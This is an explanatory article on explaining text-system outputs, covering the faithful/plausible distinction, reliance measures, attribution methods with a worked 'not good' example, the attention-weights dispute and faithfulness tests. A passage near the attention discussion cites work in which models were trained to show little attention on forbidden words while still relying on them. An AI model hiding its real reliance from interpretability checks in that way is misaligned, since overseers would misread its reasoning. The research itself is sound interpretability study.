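# Explaining the output of AI text systems, and whether explanations help people judge it

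## What explaining a text system's output means

In research on artificial intelligence, an explanation is anything that shows a person why a system produced a particular output. For a text system, it might be a few highlighted words in a message that a filter marked as spam, a list of similar past messages, a link to a source, or a paragraph of reasons. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It aims to help people decide whether to accept an output when they cannot follow the computation behind it. Explanations may not achieve this, and researchers have tested their effect less often than one might expect.

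Text systems are broadly either classifiers or language models. A text classifier sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, and outputs a label, usually with a probability. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability might fall on "Paris". A program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens therefore comes from 200 successive predictions, each depending on all the text before it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPT models generate text in this way, whereas models such as Google's BERT read a passage in both directions at once and suit comprehension tasks such as classification.

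Both kinds now usually rest on the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) explains that, at its core, the network represents each token as a list of numbers and recomputes each list as a weighted sum over the tokens in the passage. Anyone who has the model can print every number in it, but a large model contains billions of learned numbers, and none of them is labelled. Printing them doesn't explain the output the way a hand-written rule such as "mark as spam if the message mentions a lottery" would. Developers have this problem too. Computer Weekly quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, as finding that model behaviour is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

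A reader may need to judge whether a text is true, whether its writer means to deceive, and whether a machine wrote it. Language models produce hallucinations, which are false statements in convincing prose. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that some are easy to spot, while others look right until someone checks them carefully. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) considers deception in fake product reviews. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists watermarking (a hidden signal that marks machine output) and content detection as aids for identifying machine-written text. The three judgements are independent, so a machine-written hotel review may still be accurate.

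The judgements also call for different explanations. Whether a claim is true depends on facts outside the text, so a good source may help the reader more than any account of the model's calculations. Readers who suspect deception or machine authorship seldom have such an outside check, so they usually have to rely mostly on the system's grounds for its verdict.

### Five techniques in fifty papers

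*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) classifies techniques for explaining the output of text systems. The team, at IBM Research, searched the titles of papers from four major language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and COLING) between 2013 and 2019 for words such as "explainability" and "transparent", and found 107 papers. They excluded 57 that did not treat explanation as a way to understand how a model reaches its result. That left 50 papers, which they intended as a representative sample rather than a complete one, and at least two reviewers classified each.

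Danilevsky and colleagues first distinguished explanations by scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for how the model works whatever the input. Forty-six of the papers they surveyed offered local explanations and four offered global ones. The imbalance comes partly from the survey's focus on justifying predictions. But they also suspected that researchers seldom present rule lists and decision trees as explainable AI because these models are obviously readable, and that the field therefore neglects a good test bed for evaluating explanations.

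Explanation methods also differ in when they produce the explanation. A self-explaining method produces it while making the prediction, using information the model generates anyway. A post-hoc method produces it in an extra step after the prediction. Self-explaining methods account for 36 of the papers and post-hoc methods for 14. The term "self-explaining" refers only to when the explanation is produced, so the explanation may still be inaccurate.

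Within these categories the survey distinguishes five techniques. The subgroups in its overview add up as follows.

| Technique | What the explanation consists of | Papers | Usual display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A score for each part of the input, usually each word | 29 | Coloured highlights |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model that imitates the complex one | 8 | Highlights or sentences |
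| Declarative induction | Rules, trees or programs that a person can read | 7 | The rules or programs themselves |
| Example-driven | Similar cases, usually from labelled data | 3 | The examples themselves |
| Provenance-based | Some or all of the steps that led to the answer | 3 | Sentences and other forms |

Feature importance, which much later work calls feature attribution, is the most common technique. Its scores often come from attention weights or gradients, which are easy to obtain from a neural network. Surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, explain a complex model with a simpler one, but the survey notes that the simpler model can match the complex one's outputs while working by an entirely different mechanism. A single system may also combine techniques. QUINT, a question-answering system from 2017, showed users the stored query template that best matched their question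 (an example-driven explanation) and the database entries it had filled in (provenance).

Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish deriving an explanation from displaying it. Engineers derive raw material, such as a list of attention scores, and then someone, ideally a designer, decides how to show it to users. The same scores can appear as a column of decimals or as a heatmap, which highlights the text in colour. Every paper in the sample that derived importance scores used highlights. Readers need to know logic to understand a set of logical rules, although a simple template could turn the rules into sentences. The distinction also matters for experiments. If an explanation doesn't help people, the problem may be the scores or the colouring, and an experimenter who changes both at once cannot tell which.

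Explanations also differ in how much of the path from input to output they cover. The survey gives the example of programs that solve arithmetic word problems. One showed the sequence of operations that led to its answer, but not how it derived those operations from the wording of the problem. Another covered more of the process by adding sentences that described the reasoning behind each formula. A maths teacher would deduct marks for what the first program left out, but an expert user might not need it, so the survey ties the right amount of coverage to the audience. Provenance-based explanations tend to cover a good deal of the process, while example-driven ones may cover almost none of it, because a similar past case indicates that the system has precedent for its answer but not how the system reached it.

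Of the 50 papers in the survey, 32 evaluated their explanations only informally or not at all. The informal evaluations typically discussed how well a few examples matched human intuition. Twelve papers compared the explanations with a reference answer prepared in advance, and nine asked people to evaluate them (a few papers did more than one of these). The panels were small, ranging from one person to 25. A reference answer is an imperfect standard because a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. Many papers did not state which quality they were evaluating.

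Danilevsky and colleagues ended by calling for clearer terms, including an answer to whether a model counts as explainable if it displays a program but hides how it arrived at the program. They also called for better evaluation, above all with people, and for closer study of fidelity, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model actually did.

### Faithful and plausible

Most other work calls fidelity "faithfulness." Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and a plausible explanation as one that people find convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model is right.

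An explanation can help people judge a system's answers even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the system reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

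Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, because any correlation between how good explanations look and how accurate the model is will improve decisions. People also cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, since they would already have to understand the model's reasoning, and then they would not need the explanation. Faithfulness matters because a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than with no explanation.

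Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently then fails.
- A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning on them is similar. A method whose explanations change sharply after a trivial edit then fails.
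- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the words with the highest scores should then change the output.

All three are open to dispute. Two pupils can get the same sums right by different methods, and words interact. The tests are also much better at refuting a method than at confirming one. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it departs from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of it for a given model, task or type of input. They said the claim that a self-explaining method reveals a model's reasoning should be verified like any other.

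*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, adds utility as a separate quality, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as deciding correctly whether to accept a fact-checking verdict. The invented highlights are useful in this sense but not at all faithful. Other explanations describe a model's computation accurately, but nobody can use them.

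### Reliance

Experimenters mostly measure utility by reliance, which is how often a person's final decision follows the system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, separates reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually ask about in questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour they can count. The two can differ because people may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

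Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of overreliance in which a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole that they knew enough to catch.

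Accuracy alone can hide how a person relies on a system. Suppose a reader can judge 65 of 100 claims correctly without help, and a system gets 80 right. If she accepts every verdict, her accuracy rises by 15 points and her underreliance is zero, but her overreliance is total because she also accepts all 20 errors. A more ambitious goal is complementary performance, in which the person and system together do better than either alone. To achieve it, she would have to reject more wrong verdicts than correct ones.

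For this reason most of the experiments in the review ask participants to decide once unaided and again after seeing the system's advice. When a person starts out right and the system agrees, the final answer reveals nothing about discernment. The informative cases are the disagreements, and two measures isolate them:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, among those where they began wrong and the system was right.
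- Relative self-reliance is the share in which they hold to the right answer, among those where they began right and the system was wrong.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) measured relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 52 people who diagnosed invented creatures from pictures. Among participants with little at stake, the median score was 0.61 for AI reliance and 0.42 for self-reliance, so they took good advice more readily than they resisted bad advice. The task involved no text, and the proportions will differ elsewhere, but the measures apply directly to any task with right and wrong answers.

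The concepts of appropriate reliance and overreliance are harder to apply to a chatbot's reply. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A reader who accepts four correct sentences and one false one, for example, has relied on the reply both appropriately and too much. People also ask chatbots for personal advice, where there is no correct answer to check the reply against.

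### What has changed since 2020

The 2020 survey is out of date on open-ended generation. Its categories fit classifiers and question-answering systems, whose outputs are short. A word score has a clear meaning when the output is one label, but for a page of prose, a researcher must first decide which of several hundred predictions the scores should explain. Palikhe and colleagues likewise found that techniques from simpler models often transfer poorly to language models.

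The form of explanations has also changed. At most six of the 50 papers in the survey presented explanations as sentences, but chatbots now do so unprompted. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these systems rarely give an answer without supporting details or a worked derivation, probably because training rewards the fuller responses that people prefer. Such details describe why the answer is correct, but not necessarily why the model produced it. Much of explainable AI, including the 2020 survey, was about why a model produced its output. Someone checking a fact may care only about why the answer is correct, provided that the details are true.

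Written explanations also blur the line between self-explaining and post-hoc methods. A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, is self-explaining, while a reply to the follow-up question "why?" is post-hoc, but the two can look identical on screen. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* strongly preferred written explanations of fake-review verdicts to highlighted words, which is a finding about plausibility. One participant praised "a rational and in-depth explanation for the decision made".

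The gaps the survey identified are less out of date. For their ICML position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Seventy-seven per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 11 per cent included a formal definition of the goal, and 11 per cent included a user study. The model recorded what the papers claimed without checking whether the claims were correct. In a spot check of 25 answers, it agreed with human readers on 88 per cent.

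The team ran the same procedure on papers from ACL 2025, one of the conferences in the older survey, which allows a rough comparison. Feature attribution was the main subject of 58 per cent of the papers in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2025. The share that tested with people barely changed, from 18 per cent to just under 20 per cent. Of the three calls, the one for fidelity appears to have been followed most, since 55 per cent of the 2025 papers report some test of faithfulness, although Danilevsky and colleagues gave no earlier count to compare this with. The call for clear terms has been followed least, with fewer than 4 per cent of the 2025 papers giving formal definitions.

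Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use these methods, most of them academics. Forty-four per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet about three-quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers see this as a sign of unrealised potential, but it could equally reflect how persuasive explanations are. They themselves cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

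An obvious objection to their argument is that deep learning also produced working methods long before it had a theory. They reply that deep learning researchers could tell which methods to keep because predictions got measurably better, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure. The reply is persuasive, but it makes a stronger case for measuring what explanations do for people than for formal definitions.

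Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for human testing in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 used terms that suggested human evaluation. They read those 253 and confirmed a human study in 128, or 0.7 per cent of all 18,254.

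That percentage is best read as a minimum. The search covered only titles and abstracts, looking for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". The word "study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that announced a "user study" and used none of the other phrases, and nobody read the 18,001 papers that did not match. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 per cent. The conference figures of 11 to 20 per cent suggest that an error that large or larger is quite possible.

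The flaws they found in the 128 confirmed studies may be the more damaging result. Thirteen studies did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative. Such questions again measure plausibility.

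## Scoring how much each input word mattered

Feature attribution gives each word a score for how much it contributed to the output. "Contributed" can be defined in several ways, so two correctly computed scores for the same word can have opposite signs, even in a two-word review.

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores texts from 0 (certainly negative) to 1 (certainly positive). It gives "not good" 0.1, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.35 and an empty text 0.5. These figures are invented but plausible.

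The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records the difference:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the classifier's output and x the full text. Without "not", the output would be 0.9 instead of 0.1, so "not" scores −0.8. Without "good", it would be 0.35, so "good" scores −0.25. Both words made the review more negative. "Good" has this effect in this text because "not good" is more negative than "not" alone. The method needs n + 1 runs of the model for a text of n words.

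### Gradients and integrated gradients

A network converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, which words cannot, so calculus applies. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) records how fast the output would change if someone nudged each number in the embedding of word i. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish two scores that researchers compute from it:

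sensitivity(i) = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖

saliency(i) = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Sensitivity is the length of the gradient. It has no sign, and measures how much the output would react to a change in the word. Saliency multiplies the gradient by the embedding xᵢ to estimate what the word contributed to the output. Either score takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, and about one line of code. But the analyst needs access to the network's internals, so a member of the public using a commercial chatbot cannot compute either score.

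Gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of the actual input, and a well-trained model is often flat there. If a review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "loved it", the classifier may already output 0.999. Nudging any one of the words then changes almost nothing, and all three get scores near zero even though they produced the result. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this saturation by averaging gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline b, such as a text whose embeddings are all zeros, and runs in a straight line to the real input in m steps:

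IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

With enough steps, the scores for a smooth function add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

To try both methods on "not good", imagine a dial for each word, a for "not" and b for "good", running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The simplest smooth function that matches all four outputs is

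f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.15a + 0.4b − 0.65ab

With both dials at 1, the slopes are −0.8 for "not" and −0.25 for "good", the same as the deletion scores. Integrated gradients turns both dials up together and averages each word's slope along the way. The slope for "good" starts at +0.4 and falls to −0.25, averaging +0.075. The average for "not" is −0.475. The two averages add up to −0.4, which equals the drop from 0.5 to 0.1. "Good" now has a positive score because, for much of the path, "not" is turned up too little to reverse the effect of "good". A real network's output would change much less regularly, and gradients would match deletion scores only roughly.

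Integrated gradients takes m times as much computation as a plain gradient, and its scores depend on the baseline. The path also passes through embeddings that match no real word, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. Later variants that take a different path produce different scores.

### LIME and SHAP

Both LIME and SHAP can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple surrogate model around one text:

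1. Make many copies of the text with random words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original, so that lightly edited copies count for more.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present.

In symbols, zᵢ is 1 if a copy z contains word i and 0 if not, π(z) is the weight of the copy, and LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimise

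Σ π(z) · [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

The coefficient wᵢ is the score for word i. Practical versions usually limit how many words have non-zero coefficients, to keep the explanation short.

"Not good" has only four possible copies, so the fit can use them all. If all four count equally, "not" gets −0.475 and "good" gets +0.075. If each deletion halves a copy's weight, the scores become −0.58 and −0.03, so the score for "good" changes sign because of a setting that users rarely see. LIME assumes that words contribute roughly additively near the original text, and negation violates that assumption. LIME also has to run the model once for every copy, often thousands of times, and two analyses of the same text can differ because it chooses the copies at random.

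SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The Shapley value of a word is its average effect on the output over every order in which the words could join the text:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. Two words can be added in two orders. If "good" is added first, it raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. If it is added after "not", it lowers the output from 0.35 to 0.1, a change of −0.25. The average is +0.075. For "not", the two changes are −0.15 and −0.8, which average −0.475. Shapley values are complete in the same sense as integrated gradients, and here they again sum to −0.4.

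Calculating Shapley values exactly takes up to 2ⁿ runs of the model for n words, which is four for "not good" and more than a million for a 20-word sentence. SHAP therefore estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. One version fits a linear formula, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. The scores can also depend on how a word is made "absent", because deleting it, blanking its embedding and replacing it with a likely alternative can each give a different v(S).

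| Method | What a word's score measures | Cost for n words | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | Effect of the word on the finished text | n + 1 runs | −0.8 | −0.25 |
| Gradient × input | Slope at the finished text | One forward and one backward pass | −0.8 | −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope between the baseline and the text | m passes each way | −0.475 | +0.075 |
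| LIME, halving weights | Coefficient in a linear imitation near the text | One run per edited copy | −0.58 | −0.03 |
| Shapley value | Average effect over all orders of joining | Up to 2ⁿ runs if exact | −0.475 | +0.075 |

All of these rows are correct, but they measure different things. A writer who wants to know which word to cut should look at the deletion scores, which show that cutting "not" helps far more. Someone who wants to divide the gap between this review's score and a neutral 0.5 among the words needs scores that add up to that gap. A heatmap that colours "good" green or red without stating which of these it measures is close to meaningless.

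Every method in the table also leaves out how the two words interact, which is the most informative fact about the example. If the words acted separately, their effects of −0.15 and +0.4 would bring the output to 0.75. The actual output is 0.1. The difference of 0.65 comes from the combination of the two words, which one score per word cannot express. Bastings and Filippova, who favour such methods, concede that a set of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

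### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks contain attention layers, whose weights look like word scores. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then takes the weighted sum of the positions' representations. Researchers often displayed these weights as heatmaps and described the brightest words as the reason for the output. Three papers in 2019 examined this practice, mainly using recurrent networks with attention applied near the end. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a text word by word.

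In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as gradients and deletion did. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at about 0.44 and with deletion at 0.34. On posts about hockey and baseball, its agreement with gradients was only 0.07 for one of the two classes. Gradients and deletion agreed noticeably better with each other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layer with one that encoded each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.5 and 0.79. This suggests that the recurrent layer lowered agreement by mixing each word with its neighbours, so a large weight at the position of "waste" also reflects the words around it.

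Jain and Wallace's other experiment changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original. They often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative review, the original heatmap emphasised "waste" and the altered one "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01. The main exception was a set of hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

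Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the representations that enter the attention layer, which is an easier test than ranking the original words. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In their main recurrent model, it changed in 9 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5 per cent when they removed a randomly chosen weight. The largest weight therefore mattered more than a random one, but removing it usually did not change the decision.

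They then removed weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. In every model that mixed words with their neighbours, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models that did no mixing, attention did as well as gradients or better, which fits the explanation suggested by the Kendall figures. In many models, the decision flipped only after most of the weights had been removed, whatever the ranking.

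The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations and objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with everything else, they argued, so weights that someone inserts from outside, separately for each text, are not an explanation the model could have produced. That another explanation exists also does not make the first one false. They proposed four checks:

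- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to weight all words equally. On news topics its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was doing almost nothing there and the dataset could not settle the question. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For some kinds of text the weights varied a good deal anyway, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found less striking.
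- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the trained weights to a simpler network that considered each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with them, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, although the weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search. When the simpler network borrowed the adversary's weights, its score on film reviews dropped to 0.700. On anaemia notes, though, they worked as well as the originals.

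The borrowed-weights result is good evidence that attention weights carry some information about which words matter. A heatmap of those weights is still not a reliable account of one decision, because the adversary shows that a network can make nearly the same predictions while attending to different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their results should caution anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation in attention. The most practical finding, which nobody contested, is that attention weights match poorly with the results of gradients and deletion. Bastings and Filippova concluded that people who want scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them. Those methods cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one stage of it. Bastings and Filippova also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to place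 little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them.

It is less clear how far the dispute applies to current systems. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides argued mainly from experiments, which used networks with a single attention layer. A Transformer has many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. Attention also plays a larger role in translation than in text classification, so results from classifiers may not apply to translation systems. However, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a similar reason for caution when it tested a language model on instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the share on "do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over all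 heads, so they could hide a single head that behaves differently.

### When the output becomes input

All these methods grew up around classifiers, which produce one output per text. When a language model answers a prompt x with T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the probability of the answer is a product of T separate predictions:

p(answer | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

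Each factor is a classification, so any of the methods above can explain it. But the inputs now include the earlier tokens of the answer, which can receive credit for a prediction along with the prompt. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The tokens "Le chien est" best predict "noir", because a French sentence with that opening needs an adjective, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". The same method can give either answer, depending on whether the analyst includes the French words in the scoring.

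Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no definite meaning until the analyst states five choices: which score to explain, what to hold fixed, which part of the output to target, how the model generates text, and which features may receive credit. He calls these choices an attribution contract. A token held fixed stays in the input but is left out of the calculation that assigns credit.

To see how much the choices matter, he applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a small public language model, as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. When every token could receive credit, the answer's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The other 36 per cent went to the fixed markers that frame a chat, much of it to the marker that opens the text, which carries no content. When he held the earlier answer tokens fixed,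 only a little over half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

The rankings of the prompt tokens even depended on whether the method explained an output token's probability or the logarithm of that probability. The two sets of rankings correlated at only 0.47. A probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, so few users would think to ask which one a tool had used.

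A person investigating an invented fact in a summary may see that the heatmap attributes the error mostly to the summary's own words just before it, and conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The heatmap correctly shows which words helped predict the next token, but the investigator wanted to know which passage in the source caused the error. Which question they ask determines whether they change how the model generates text or fix a passage in the document.

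Holding the earlier tokens fixed has a drawback of its own, because the prompt also works through them. In a maths problem, a sentence in the prompt may determine an intermediate result, which then determines the answer. If the analyst counts only direct influence on the answer, that sentence gets little or no credit. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the indirect routes too. Their method, CAGE, begins with any ordinary attribution method and computes how strongly every earlier token influenced each generated one. It sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each token add up to 1. It then multiplies influences along every route back to the prompt and adds the routes together. With the rescaled influences in a matrix A and the identity matrix written as I, the total is

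Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose 70 per cent of the influence on an answer comes from an intermediate step and 30 per cent comes directly from the second sentence of the prompt. The intermediate step is itself influenced 80 per cent by the first sentence and 20 per cent by the second. A method that counts only direct influence would give the first sentence a score of zero. A method that also counts influence through the intermediate step would give it 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the second sentence 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

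Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured coverage, meaning how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. Across five attribution methods and four models, CAGE improved coverage by 40 per cent on average and scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains came mostly from methods that blank out or replace whole sentences. Results with integrated gradients were mixed, and on one model coverage fell from 0.160 to 0.151. The measure assumes that the model used every necessary sentence about equally, as a textbook solution would, but the model may not work that way. CAGE also discards negative influence, so it can miss words such as "not" that matter because they make an answer less likely.

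### Testing the scores

Researchers commonly test whether word scores are faithful by removing or keeping words according to their scores and measuring how much the output changes. Below, f is the probability of the model's original output and r is a set of the highest-scoring words.

- **Deletion:** remove words from the highest score downwards and track f after each removal. The faster f falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test adds words in the same order to an empty text.
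- **Comprehensiveness:** f(x) − f(x without r). A large value means that the model needed the chosen words.
- **Sufficiency:** f(x) − f(r alone). A small value means that the chosen words are nearly enough by themselves.

The invented classifier gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative. If the explanation selects "not", comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25, both good results. If it selects "good", comprehensiveness is 0.25 and sufficiency is 0.8, both bad results. These tests favor methods that score words by deleting them, because the tests also work by deleting words.

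A deeper weakness is that the edited texts are unlike anything in the model's training data. A review without its highest-scoring words may be gibberish. Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may then fall because the text is strange, whether or not the missing words mattered. LIME and SHAP have the same problem when they calculate their scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids leaving gaps in the text. It compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with the response's average probability over every token that could appear in a given position, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. The score is the logarithm of the ratio. For "not good", the method would compare "not" with words such as "very", "so" and "pretty" instead of with a gap. The exact calculation covers the model's entire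 vocabulary for each token scored, and the analyst needs the model's probabilities, which chatbots do not usually provide.

In 2024, Zhao and Shan tried to make the edits less drastic. Their tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which is between 0 and 1, and blank out the rest. To test comprehensiveness, they reverse the probabilities, so high-scoring words are more likely to be blanked out. Both tests measure how far the model's predictions shift, relative to the shift from blanking out every word, and a higher result is better on both.

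Methods that give words higher scores keep more of the text, which skews the comparison. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on film reviews. One method kept 8 words on average, integrated gradients kept 18, and random scores kept 80. On the soft sufficiency test, random scores got 0.132 and the six established methods got between 0.032 and 0.089, so the test wrongly ranked random scores above all six.

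Huang and Chan corrected it by making every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. They raise all of a method's scores sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that their average over the m tokens equals the target:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

For instance, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Setting α = 0.5 changes them to 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average to 0.6 but keeps their order. The team repeated the tests for values of π from 5 to 95 per cent and measured the area under the resulting curve.

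They ran the corrected tests on five datasets and two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On sufficiency, all eight attribution methods now beat random scores on average, but not by much. The methods ranged from 0.46 to 0.51 on one model, compared with 0.43 for random scores, and from 0.42 to 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.37. No method was best throughout. Raw attention did about as well as the gradient methods, which is better than the 2019 dispute would have suggested.

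The comprehensiveness results are harder to interpret. On one model, three of the eight methods averaged below random scores, and Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, came first. A single dataset of yes-or-no questions dominates these averages because its values are several times larger than those of the other datasets. Without it, only one method stays below random and Grad-ELLM drops to fourth. On the other model, all the results fell between 0.49 and 0.52, with random scores at 0.50.

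Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text's expected content. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need a lot of context to work at all or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the result casts doubt on heatmaps that highlight three or four words, because the methods showed the least advantage over chance for their top few words.

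Other recent comparisons are more favourable, but they used the older kind of test. Walker and Ewetz found that CAGE beat the direct-influence version of the same method in all 80 of their main deletion comparisons, by 11 per cent on average on fact-listing and question-answering tasks and 16 per cent on maths problems. They removed whole sentences, which leaves the remaining text more readable than removing single words does. In the experiment on OLMoE, Nguyen found that integrated gradients beat random orderings for 91 per cent of the generated tokens in a deletion test and 78 per cent in an insertion test.

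The OLMoE rankings did this well even though completeness had failed. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can switch abruptly as integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real text, causing jumps that the gradients do not reflect. With 50 steps, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should have added up to was 121 per cent of that change, and with 200 steps it was still 47 per cent. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did in the deletion test, so whether a method meets a mathematical guarantee is a poor guide to whether its rankings are useful. Nguyen also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing at some well-defined tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on a misleading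 feature.

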